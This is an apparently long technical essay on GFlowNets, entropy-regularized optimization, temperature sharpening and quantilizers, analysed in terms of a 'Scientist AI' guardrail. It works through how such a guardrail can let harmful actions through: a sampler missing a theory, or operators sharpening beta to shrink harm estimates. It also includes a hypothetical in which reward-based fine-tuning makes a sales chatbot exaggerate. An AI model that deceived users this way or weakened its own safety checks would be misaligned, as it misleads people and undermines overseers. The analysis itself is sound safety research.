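Language models can generate much larger objects than diagrams with a few dozen arrows. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), Hu and colleagues treat a chain of reasoning as something to infer, much like a theory. A language model normally writes from left to right, so it can easily continue a question with reasoning and then an answer. It is much harder to sample the reasoning between a given question and a given answer in proportion to its probability, because there are too many possible texts to consider each one. They train the model to do this with a GFlowNet objective, and they report that the resulting variety helps when a system combines the answers from several chains, a step that resembles averaging over theories.

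In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the trajectory balance loss to models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters that solve mathematics and programming problems. They compared it with standard reinforcement learning methods that maximize reward, including PPO and GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, across six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | FlowRL | PPO | GRPO |
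|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 35.6 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| 32 billion | 48.4 | 43.3 | 38.3 |

FlowRL also did best on all three programming benchmarks. On AMC 2023, a set of mathematics problems, it did worse than both PPO and GRPO at both model sizes, by as much as ten percentage points with the smaller model. Zhu and colleagues also had another language model rate how much the solutions to a set of competition problems varied, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO.

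These results show that a loss from the GFlowNet literature can train fairly large models without sacrificing performance. They are weaker evidence that such a model could sample theories from a posterior. The reward in FlowRL depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the target also favors solutions that the original model was already likely to write, but it includes no prior over theories or likelihood of data.

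Zhu and colleagues also had to change the loss to make it work with long texts. They divide the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which keeps training stable but means that zero loss no longer corresponds exactly to the target distribution. Another correction accounts for training on texts written by an older version of the model. Without it, the smaller model's average accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below every reward-maximizing method in the comparison. An inexact match to the target distribution doesn't matter for solving mathematics problems as long as accuracy goes up, but a guardrail that averages over theories needs the proportions to be right, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure them.

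### Theories the sampler never visits

The proof that zero loss gives the right proportions requires zero loss on every possible route. But training measures the loss only on routes that the sampler tries, so it can miss a serious error.

Suppose that early in training, the sampler in the three-theory example almost always stops after one clause, adding a second with a probability of only one in a million. It could then learn Z = 0.32 and start with x 62.5% of the time and y 37.5% of the time. For A, the two sides of the balance are 0.32 × 0.625 = 0.20 and 0.20. For B, they are 0.32 × 0.375 = 0.12 and 0.12. The loss on both routes is practically zero.

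The loss on a route to C would be about 150, but the sampler builds C only once in a million attempts, so C adds about 0.00015 to the average loss. Training would therefore seem almost finished. A guardrail that averaged over the network's samples would again report 1% and allow the action. The learned total is also too low, at 0.32 instead of 0.40, but nobody would notice without already knowing about C.

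The usual remedy is to make the sampler explore. A GFlowNet can also learn from objects that weren't sampled from its own probabilities, so developers can mix in random steps, as Deleu and colleagues did, or flatten the probabilities during training. In the example, a few random steps would soon produce C, and the large loss would correct the error. In a bigger space, random steps are nearly useless by themselves. With 20 variables there are 380 possible arrows, and a sampler that added ten of them at random would produce a particular ten-arrow diagram roughly once in 10¹⁹ attempts.

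The sampler therefore has to guess where good theories are from the ones it has already found. Bengio and colleagues write in *GFlowNet Foundations* that if the peaks of the reward have no common structure for the network to learn, training a GFlowNet is as intractable as the MCMC search it replaces.

Whitammer and colleagues tested this kind of guessing on artificial grids, where the reward is high near each corner and very low in the wide areas between them. With enough training, the GFlowNets came close to the correct distribution, even when the reward between the peaks was about 2,500 times lower than at the peaks. Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues sped up learning on such grids by having the sampler look several steps ahead (*Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2024).

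However, the grids are very regular, so finding high rewards in a few corners is a good reason to try the others. It is not obvious that scientific theories follow a similar pattern. The grids are also small enough that researchers can calculate the correct distribution and measure how far off the sampler is, which they cannot do for theories about the world at large.

The sampler must also represent each mode it finds accurately. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between missing a mode altogether and misjudging its shape in their paper on Scientist AI. A sampler that misjudges the shape has found roughly the right theory but gets some details wrong, or draws too few samples around it. This can be just as dangerous for a guardrail as missing the mode. If the sampler found C but gave it a weight of 4% instead of 20%, the estimated probability of harm would be 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.9, or about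 4.6%, and the guardrail would allow the action because the estimate is just under the 5% threshold.

Bengio and colleagues expect misjudged shapes to be the easier problem. They suggest using existing techniques to estimate the size of the network's errors, and making the guardrail stricter where the network's estimates are less certain. They call this kind of doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation can reduce it without new data. In the example, an error margin of even one percentage point would block the action.

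An error margin is less likely to help with a theory that the sampler has never built, since nothing it has sampled indicates that the theory exists. Another search method can sometimes find what the sampler missed. On the protein data, for instance, MC³ found a group of diagrams with a higher score than any that Deleu and colleagues' GFlowNet sampled. But if a comparison finds no missing theories, the sampler may still have missed some.

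## Proportional sampling as entropy-regularized optimization

A GFlowNet samples theories in proportion to their reward, while an optimizer looks for the theory with the highest reward. But proportional sampling also solves a maximization problem. If we score a distribution over theories by its expected log reward plus its entropy, a measure of randomness, the highest-scoring distribution gives each theory a probability proportional to its reward. Researchers call this entropy-regularized optimization. A posterior sampler is therefore a soft optimizer in a formal sense, although we can infer little from this about whether it has goals.

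### Expected log reward plus entropy

Entropy measures how random a distribution is. For a distribution p over objects x, it is

S(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over all the objects. Entropy is zero if p always picks the same object and highest if every object is equally likely. We want the distribution that maximizes

F(p) = Σ p(x) log R(x) + S(p)

Both terms are averages over p, so we can merge them:

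F(p) = Σ p(x) log [ R(x) / p(x) ]

Now let Z be the total reward of all the objects, and write P*(x) = R(x) / Z for the proportional distribution. Substituting Z × P*(x) for R(x) gives

F(p) = log Z − Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / P*(x) ]

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from P*, which measures in nats how much p differs from P*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since log Z doesn't depend on p, F(p) reaches its maximum of log Z exactly when p equals P*.

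Physicists call P* a Boltzmann distribution. If we define the energy of x as −log R(x), the probability of x is proportional to exp(−energy), so low-energy states are the most common, but higher-energy states still occur.

For the three theories in the guardrail example, with rewards of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, the scores work out as follows.

| Distribution over A, B and C | Expected log reward | Entropy | Total |
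|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (the MAP choice) | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| One third each | −2.09 | 1.10 | −0.99 |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (the posterior) | −1.95 | 1.03 | −0.92 |

The MAP choice has the highest expected log reward but zero entropy. The posterior has a lower expected log reward but enough entropy that the sum of the two reaches its maximum, log 0.40.

The objective has to use the logarithm of the reward. If we maximized expected reward plus entropy instead, the best distribution would be proportional to exp(R), which in this example gives each theory a probability of roughly one third.

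### The prior as a base and fit to data as a score

When the objects are theories, the reward is the prior times the likelihood, so its logarithm is a sum of two terms. The log prior combines with the entropy to form another KL divergence:

F(p) = Σ p(H) log P(D | H) − KL(p ‖ prior)

The posterior is therefore the distribution that maximizes expected log-likelihood minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The maximum value is log P(D). Statisticians call F(p) the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds this value. Variational inference maximizes F(p) over the distributions a model can represent.

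In the example, the normalized priors are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Keeping the prior unchanged gives an expected log-likelihood of −2.876 and no penalty. Moving to the posterior raises the expected log-likelihood to −2.847 with a penalty of 0.015 nats, for a better total of −2.862. Putting all the probability on C, the theory that fits best, would raise the expected log-likelihood further to −2.526, but the penalty would be 1.946 nats, for a total of −4.472.

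A posterior sampler is a soft optimizer that starts from the prior and uses fit to the data as its score. This resembles mild optimization, since the system pursues a score but is penalized for moving away from a base distribution. However, the penalty keeps the same weight as data accumulate, while differences in log-likelihood between theories can keep growing. With enough observations, even a theory that predicts each one only slightly better than its rival will end up with nearly all the posterior probability. A sampler would then almost always choose that theory, as a maximizer would. This is reasonable for a system that estimates what is true, because strong evidence should settle a question, but it means the penalty doesn't guarantee a result close to the prior.

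### Counting routes instead of objects

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, also called maximum-entropy or soft reinforcement learning, applies the same idea to a sequence of decisions. The agent maximizes its total reward, as usual, plus a bonus at each step for the entropy of its choice. If the only reward is log R(x) for the finished object x, and the bonus has a weight of one, the best policy takes each complete route with probability proportional to R(x) for the object it produces.

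The entropy bonus applies to routes, so the soft agent, unlike a GFlowNet, counts an object once for each route that builds it. Suppose two molecules have equal rewards. Only one sequence of steps builds the first, but two build the second, because two of its fragments can be added in either order. The soft agent takes each of the three equally rewarded routes a third of the time, so it produces the second molecule with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3, instead of 1/2 each.

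The soft agent is correctly maximizing its own objective. Its three equally likely routes have an entropy of 1.10. If it gave the first molecule half of the probability and split the rest evenly between the two routes to the second, the entropy would fall to 1.04, with no gain in reward.

In general, the soft agent samples an object x in proportion to n(x) × R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved this in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), which introduced GFlowNets. Bengio and colleagues concluded in *GFlowNet Foundations* that the two methods are equivalent only if the possible building steps form a tree, with exactly one route to each object.

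In some important cases, the possible routes form a tree. For example, a language model that writes from left to right has only one route to each text, so it needs no correction for route counts. Causal diagrams do need the correction because their arrows can be added in any order, so several routes can lead to the same diagram.

*Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) points out that any such process becomes a tree if each partial object includes a record of the steps that built it. This doesn't remove the bias by itself, because the second molecule would then appear at the end of two branches. If each branch received the full reward, the agent would still produce that molecule twice as often as the first.

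### Correcting the reward

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, removed the need for the tree condition by changing the reward in the reinforcement learning problem, so that the equivalence holds for all the graphs that GFlowNets use. The agent still receives log R(x) at the end, but it also receives log P_B for each building step, where P_B is the backward policy's probability of undoing that step. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, these added terms never increase the agent's total reward.

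An even backward policy adds log(1/2) to the return of each route to the second molecule, which halves the route's weight. If both molecules have reward R, the route to the first has weight R and the two routes to the second have weight R/2 each, so the agent now produces each molecule half of the time. This correction works for any number of routes to a molecule because their backward probabilities add up to one, as in the proof for trajectory balance.

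This reward correction works only when the entropy bonus has a weight of exactly one. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) generalized the result to other weights, by scaling the correction to match, and to cases where the reward for an object arrives in installments. They also proved that trajectory balance is equivalent to path consistency learning, a 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm, once the reward includes the correction. Without the correction, soft reinforcement learning still differs from a GFlowNet because it controls the probability of each way of building an object, whereas a GFlowNet controls the probability of each finished object.

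Under this equivalence, the logarithm of a flow corresponds to what reinforcement learning researchers call a value, the total that an agent can expect from that point on, as *Generative Flow Networks* explains for trees. In the three-theory example, the flow out of the empty theory is 0.40, and its logarithm is −0.92, which matches the maximum in the table above.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested their result by training samplers with a soft variant of deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. On artificial grids, the soft variant approached the correct distribution faster than the GFlowNet losses when all methods used the same fixed backward policy. On the molecule task from the GFlowNet literature, its sampling probabilities tracked the rewards better than those from trajectory balance and detailed balance. Their theory doesn't cover backward policies that change during training.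 On some grids, learning the backward policy allowed one GFlowNet loss to overtake their method.

They also proved that the shortfall of any policy from the maximum value equals the KL divergence of its distribution over routes from the correct one. A policy whose value is close to the maximum must therefore sample from nearly the right distribution, but it can still miss a theory entirely. If C had a posterior weight of 5%, and the sampler never produced it but sampled A and B in the right ratio, the shortfall would be only −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. The guardrail would report 1% instead of about 5.5% and allow the action.

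### A sampler trained with PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use to fine-tune language models. It collects a batch of attempts, raises the probability of steps that did better than expected, and limits how much the objective can improve from changing the policy in one update. Bengio, Jain and colleagues tried PPO in the paper that introduced GFlowNets and got poor results.

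*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, June 2026) explained the failure and fixed it. The original attempt lacked the penalties for building steps and the entropy bonus that the equivalence requires. The new version adds both. With only the final reward and no entropy bonus, the best policy builds the single object with the highest reward every time. In the update rule, the entropy bonus is a KL penalty, with a weight of one, between the new policy and the one that collected the batch.

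On three problems small enough for the correct distribution to be calculated, the new method matched or beat trajectory balance, detailed balance and several other methods, even when it used each batch only once. Using each batch several times made it more efficient. It also did better than the other methods on two larger problems involving molecules.

The KL penalty made little difference when the method passed over each batch four times. With 16 or 32 passes, training without the penalty stopped improving further from the correct distribution than training with it. Training without PPO's usual limit on updates failed entirely with that many passes.

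The FlowRL experiments on mathematics problems compared a GFlowNet loss with reward-maximizing methods, including PPO. Here, with a different reward and an entropy term, PPO trains a proportional sampler. Whether a system maximizes reward or samples proportionally therefore depends on the full objective, and replacing reinforcement learning with a GFlowNet loss is not in itself a safety measure.

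Reinforcement learning typically alternates between evaluating a policy, which means estimating how much reward it will earn, and improving it. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) shows that evaluation alone can be enough to recover reward matching. A sampler could therefore reach the same output distribution with or without policy improvement during training.

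### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The equivalence also works in the other direction, turning a standard form of reinforcement learning into Bayesian inference. Developers often fine-tune a language model by maximizing a reward, such as a prediction of which answers people will prefer, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With π₀ for the original model, π for the new one, r(x) for the reward of a text and λ for the weight of the penalty, the objective is

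expected r(x) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / λ) / Z

If a model is trained to maximize a reward r(x) with a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the original model, the best model has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(x) / λ) as the likelihood. Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring texts, a failure called distribution collapse.

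In one of their examples, r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With λ set to 1, fine-tuning amounts to conditioning the original model on its output being inoffensive. This is a natural use of Bayes' theorem, but the formula works with any other reward too. For example, a sales chatbot might originally describe a product honestly 90% of the time and exaggerate 10% of the time. Exaggeration sells better, so its reward is 3 points higher. With λ = 1, the weight of exaggeration relative to honesty is multiplied by exp(3), or about 20, and the fine-tuned chatbot exaggerates about 69% of the time. The result is mathematically a posterior, but the "evidence" is that a description sells, which has no bearing on whether it is true.

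Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning because it degenerates without the KL penalty. Methods that match a target distribution, by contrast, can work well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. Tiapkin and colleagues use much the same mathematics to describe sampling as reinforcement learning. Both descriptions are valid, so choosing one doesn't settle whether a system is an agent.

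Their distinction between modeling and inference is more useful. Modeling means choosing the target distribution, and inference means finding a way to sample from it. Either can go wrong without the other. The sales chatbot's target is bad, though the chatbot may approximate it perfectly. A Scientist AI that misses theory C has a good target but approximates it badly.

The mathematics also describes the end point of training, which real systems may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls such limiting results "only suggestive of in-practice behavior". For example, developers may stop training when the model has moved a certain distance from the original, instead of letting an explicit penalty determine where it ends up. Korbak and colleagues note that their account doesn't explain some regularities in how reward rises during fine-tuning.

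### From the same optimum to the same kind of system

A posterior sampler and a soft reinforcement learning agent can have the same optimum. This doesn't imply that the sampler is an agent with a goal, or that a KL-penalized agent is as disinterested as a Bayesian reasoner, because almost anything random is the optimum of some objective of this form. For any distribution with no zero probabilities, we can define the reward of each outcome as its probability. The distribution then maximizes expected log reward plus entropy. For example, the outcomes of a loaded die that lands on six half the time follow a distribution that maximizes such an objective, even though the die has no goals.

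We can also divide the objective into a base and a score in more than one way. We first described the posterior as a trade-off between log reward and entropy, which amounts to starting from a uniform distribution, and then as a trade-off between fit and distance from the prior. These descriptions use different bases and scores but give the same distribution. Calling a system a "soft optimizer" therefore tells us little until we know which base and score the term refers to and where they come from.

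Judging systems by their optimum still has some merit. Two systems that give the same probabilities for every possible input are indistinguishable by their answers, and those answers have the same effects in the world. A sampler that produced the exact posterior for every question would be just as accurate if PPO had trained it. But real networks only approximate their targets, and mostly on the kinds of input that training covered. Two networks that agree on those inputs could behave very differently on unusual questions, where the derivation no longer constrains them.

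The objective also doesn't specify what the score measures. In *SkillFlow*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a variant of trajectory balance to train a language model as the supervisor of an AI agent. The supervisor chooses actions and skills, another model carries them out, and the supervisor uses the results to decide what to do next. Its reward measures how well the system completes the task, and training pushes it to choose action sequences with probability proportional to a power of that reward. The system also adds skills to its library and removes others during training. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed other methods on tasks including question answering, coding and decision-making in interactive environments. Like the earlier system that picked plans in proportion to their profits, it favors strategies because they succeed.

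A sampler of causal diagrams interacts much less with the world. Bengio and colleagues describe a GFlowNet's steps as internal actions that control a computation, unlike the actions of an agent in an external environment it doesn't fully understand. Adding an arrow changes only the diagram, and the sampler gets no extra reward if people act on the theory. These are good reasons to regard the task as different from SkillFlow's, but they come from the choice of actions and reward, not from proportional sampling.

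Even with a purely epistemic reward, the optimum specifies only which probabilities the network should produce. One network might produce them by weighing evidence, while another might have learned to pursue some other aim that accurate answers serve during training. Both could get the same score, and the derivation would not distinguish them.

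## Temperature and the shift from sampling toward maximization

A GFlowNet can move from proportional sampling almost all the way to maximization without any change to its architecture or training loss. Its developers only have to raise the reward to a power, β, before training. The sampler's target is then

P_β(x) = R(x)^β / Z_β

where Z_β is the sum of R(x)^β over all the objects. Researchers call β the inverse temperature because it plays the role of 1/temperature in physics, where cold systems spend most of their time in their lowest-energy states.

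At β = 0, the sampler draws every object with equal probability, regardless of reward. At β = 1, it samples in proportion to reward. As β approaches infinity, all the probability goes to the object with the highest reward. An object with twice the reward of another is twice as likely to appear at β = 1, 16 times as likely at β = 4, and 1,024 times as likely at β = 10. In entropy-regularized optimization, the entropy bonus has a weight of 1/β, so raising β makes randomness count for less in the objective.

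Developers therefore partly control how mildly a sampler optimizes by choosing the exponent β. For most rewards, β = 1 is not special, because squaring the reward and sampling at β = 1 is the same as keeping the original reward and sampling at β = 2. For a posterior, Bayes' theorem fixes the scale. The prior and the likelihood each enter to the first power, and any other exponent gives a different distribution.

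### Sharpening the three theories

In the guardrail example, only theory C predicts that the proposed action will probably do harm. The guardrail blocks any action with an estimated probability of harm above 5%. The table shows the effect of raising the three theories' rewards to different powers.

| β | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Estimated harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
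| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.307 | blocks |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.188 | blocks |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.104 | blocks |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.030 | allows |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | allows |

The decision flips at a β of just over 3.1, although the evidence is the same in every row.

Sharpening can also raise the estimate. If A were the theory that predicted harm, the estimate would go from 0.455 at β = 1 to 0.78 at β = 4. But the guardrail would block the action in both cases because its threshold is so low. Sharpening mostly changes the decision when only the less probable theories predict harm, which is when averaging over theories is most useful.

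Developers can also sharpen a sampler after training by raising the probability of each building step to a power and renormalizing. With the step probabilities from the earlier flow table and a power of 2, this lowers the weight of C to 0.06, whereas sharpening the finished theories lowers it to 0.11. The sampler can build C by two routes, each with a probability of 0.1. Sharpening the finished theories squares the total (0.2² = 0.04), while sharpening the steps roughly squares each route before adding them (0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02). With sharpened steps, the guardrail would allow the action at a power of about 2.2. A complicated theory with thousands of routes could lose much more of its weight.

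### Concentration that comes from data

A posterior can also become concentrated because the evidence is strong. Let n be the number of observations, and let L(H) be theory H's average loss, the average of −log(probability) over the observations. The likelihood is then exp(−n × L(H)), so

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × exp(−n × L(H))

Here n has the position of an inverse temperature, which is why enough data can justify a posterior that is almost a MAP choice.

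However, n multiplies only the fit to the data, while β also raises the prior to a power. In the example, A leads only because it is simple. If the guardrail had four times as much data with the same pattern, each likelihood would be the fourth power of its original value. The priors would still be in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, and the posterior weights would become 0.27 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.45 for C. The estimated probability of harm would rise to about 41%, whereas setting β = 4 on the original data lowers it to 3%.

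*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) describes a variant that raises only the likelihood to a power. A power of 4 is equivalent to counting every observation four times, so the evidence would not justify the resulting weights.

When observations can't separate two causal models, their posterior weights keep the ratio set by the prior, however much data there is. Sharpening with β = 10 would turn a 60:40 split between them into about 98:2, removing most of the uncertainty without any evidence favoring either model.

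### Exponents in molecule design

High exponents are routine in molecule design. In the paper that introduced GFlowNets, Bengio and colleagues trained a sampler with β = 4 to check that its rewards shifted upward as expected, and listed β = 10 among their settings for the molecule task. At β = 10, a molecule that scores 8 is about 3.8 times as likely to be sampled as one that scores 7, compared with 1.14 times at β = 1. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) uses exponents of 1 and 16. *TacoGFN* (2023), which designs drug candidates to fit particular proteins, calls the focus that the exponent gives crucial for finding high-reward candidates.

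Kim, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, made β an input to the network so that one trained sampler can work at many temperatures. Their network divides its scores for the possible next steps by a learned number that depends on β, and a smaller divisor concentrates probability on the highest-scoring steps. The total exponent is β times a base exponent, which ranges from 3 to 8 depending on the task. When they searched for RNA sequences that bind to a target, the base was 8 and β varied from 2 to 3, for a total of 16 to 24.

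Training at a single high β was often unstable, but a network trained at lower values could extrapolate to higher ones. On one artificial grid, a version of the network trained with β between 1 and 3 was tested at β = 5. Its error was little more than a third of that of an ordinary GFlowNet trained at β = 5. Experiments also included sampling with β as high as 5,000. In two tasks, the network was trained only on the lower-scoring half of the available data, and at high β it generated objects that scored better than anything in that half. An operator can push such a network's sampling close to maximization by changing one input, β, without retraining.

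Sharper sampling can find more kinds of good molecule. *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (2023) drew 5,000 molecules from each of several GFlowNets with different exponents, and the number of distinct groups of high-scoring molecules increased with the exponent. But this measure ignores molecules below a score threshold. A similar count of high-reward theories could go up while Theory C, which has the lowest reward of the three, disappeared.

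### Cold posteriors

A chemist who wants the best molecules has an obvious reason to raise β. The reason is less obvious for Bayesian statisticians, but they often raise it because doing so can improve predictions.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many sampled settings of a network's weights. Each setting is a "theory". Wenzel and colleagues express sharpening as a temperature T, equal to 1/β. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved significantly at temperatures below 1/10, and even at T = 1/10,000 the sampled networks together did better than the single network. On a set of film reviews, the best temperatures were between about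 0.01 and 0.2, or β between about 5 and 100. They named the improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

They also found earlier papers that sampled at temperatures from 1/5 to below 1/1,000. In two of these papers, the sharpening began as an accident in the code. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

When Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the same model and prior that they used for inference, T = 1 gave the best predictions, as it should in theory. This suggests that some of their assumptions were wrong for real data. They suspected the prior, because networks sampled from it put most photographs into the same few classes, but changing the prior's width didn't remove the effect.

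Later papers offer several partial explanations. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect using any one of the three factors in its title. Curation matters because dataset builders may keep only the images whose labels everyone agrees on. Each label is then stronger evidence than the model assumes, which partly justifies counting it more than once. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation accounts for only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* argues that the effect is always a sign of underfitting, meaning the posterior at T = 1 fits the data less closely than it should.

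These results complicate the case for keeping β at 1. Wenzel and colleagues found that cold posteriors also improved calibration, meaning the sharpened probabilities were closer to actual frequencies. If a Scientist AI had a poor prior, sharpening might make it more accurate on ordinary questions. But sharpening would reduce the weight of every minority theory, including those whose weights were already right, so correcting the prior would be better.

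The posterior can also be too confident. If none of the theories under consideration is true, it can still concentrate on whichever fits best. Wenzel and colleagues note that statisticians have used temperatures above 1 to slow this down. A Scientist AI's theories will probably all be approximations, so it might need a β below 1.

### Power sampling in language models

Language models provide a more direct comparison between sharpening and reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled whole responses from a model with probability proportional to p^β, where p is the model's original probability for the response. They used no further training and no reward.

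The procedure generates a response in blocks of 192 tokens (short pieces of text). After each block, it picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that favor the more probable text. It makes ten of these attempts per block. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), so with enough attempts it would sample from the sharpened distribution exactly.

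An exponent of 4 worked best. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems (MATH500), programming problems (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA). Karan and Du did the reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, training on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
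| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, β = 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On the mathematics problems, power sampling achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

Low-temperature sampling is the standard way to sharpen a language model, but it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with probability 0.4, while another leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. At β = 2, power sampling weights the openings by 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it picks the first 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling weights them by 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it picks the first only 31% of the time. Power sampling therefore favors openings that lead to one very probable response, a tendency Karan and Du describe as an implicit bias towards planning.

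Karan and Du also measured how often at least one of several responses to a MATH500 problem was correct. Power sampling did better than GRPO whenever they allowed more than one response, and with many responses it matched the original model, so an exponent of 4 still left a good deal of variety. Accuracy was fairly stable for exponents of 2 or more, but they point out that the most probable response isn't necessarily the best-reasoned one.

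*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found smaller benefits on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, using the same exponent and a 4-billion-parameter model. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0% with or without power sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, it rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, about the same as when the model always chose the most probable next token. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled.

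Computation is becoming less of an obstacle. Karan and Du's method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by concentrating on the few points in a text where the model is most uncertain, because the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly there. In a Scientist AI, this uncertainty might reflect a real disagreement between theories.

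Developers can use these methods to sharpen a pure predictor and get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Sharpening favors text that was already probable and uses no reward from the world, so the model needn't acquire a goal. But the performance gains give developers a reason to move away from β = 1 even if they avoid reinforcement learning.

### What would hold β at 1

Bengio and colleagues claim that the training objective of the 2025 design has a single optimal solution. Such an objective discourages sharpening during training. If the inference machine learned from theories sampled in the posterior proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, assigning them the β = 4 weights instead would raise its average loss by 0.46 nats per example.

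But the trajectory balance loss has a unique optimal distribution for every β, so uniqueness alone doesn't single out β = 1. The optimum is the posterior if developers supply the reward R and the sharpened distribution if they supply R⁴, and more compute would bring the network closer to whichever one they chose. The choice of β = 1 comes from the decision to target the Bayesian posterior, which the 2026 paper makes a requirement for the training objective. Because nobody can calculate that posterior, outsiders would find it hard to check whether a system meets the requirement.

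Training also has no control over what people do with the probabilities afterward. Suppose someone sharpens the guardrail's final answer of 18.8%. At β = 2, it becomes

0.188² / (0.188² + 0.812²) = 0.051

or 5.1%, and at β = 4 it becomes 0.3%. Sharpening the latent statements in the 2026 design would have a similar effect. In the bridge example, the Predictor gives a hidden crack a probability of 10%. At β = 2, the system would sample a crack only 1.2% of the time, and the estimated chance of failure would fall from 6.9% to 1.7%.

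A consistency check could detect the error in the bridge example, because the Predictor would still output 6.9% when queried directly. But it wouldn't detect sharpening applied to the whole distribution, because raising the probability of every complete description of the world to the same power and renormalizing gives another consistent set of probabilities.

Calibration tests are more promising. If the posterior is well calibrated, about 19 of 100 actions like the one in the example would cause harm, while the β = 4 system would predict 3. But the test needs a record of outcomes, and there is hardly any for catastrophes. The cold posterior results also suggest that with a poor prior, a calibration test on ordinary questions could favor a β above 1.

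Operators may have their own reasons to sharpen, since false alarms waste time and money. In the three-theory example, setting β to 4 would lower the estimate to 3% and let the action through. Raising the threshold from 5% to 20% would also let it through, but the guardrail would still report an 18.8% probability of harm, so everyone could see how much risk the operator had accepted.

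## Posterior sampling compared with quantilizers

Researchers who want mild optimization mostly want a limit on how much harm a system can do when its objective leaves something out. Quantilizers provide such a limit, unlike the entropy bonus and the exponent β. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a 2016 workshop paper and proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of what its base distribution would cause. We can check whether a similar bound holds for a posterior, with the prior as the base distribution.

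### What a mild optimizer should guarantee

The Alignment Forum's page on mild optimization distinguishes mild optimizers from two similar kinds of system. A low-impact system tries to keep its side effects small, but it may minimize the measured impact as hard as it can and so exploit any flaw in the measure. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, so it could choose an extreme plan, as in the paperclip example, or build a maximizer and hand the task to it. The page therefore treats reflective stability as the main difficulty, because a mild optimizer shouldn't count building a stronger optimizer as a mild solution. According to the page, a mild optimizer should also have a parameter that sets how mild it is.

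A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system that must make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't account for the possibility of causing a crash. Suppose a human trader is equally likely to follow any of a million plans, and only the most profitable one causes a crash. A maximizer always chooses that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the 10,000 most profitable plans, so its probability of causing a crash is 1 in 10,000.

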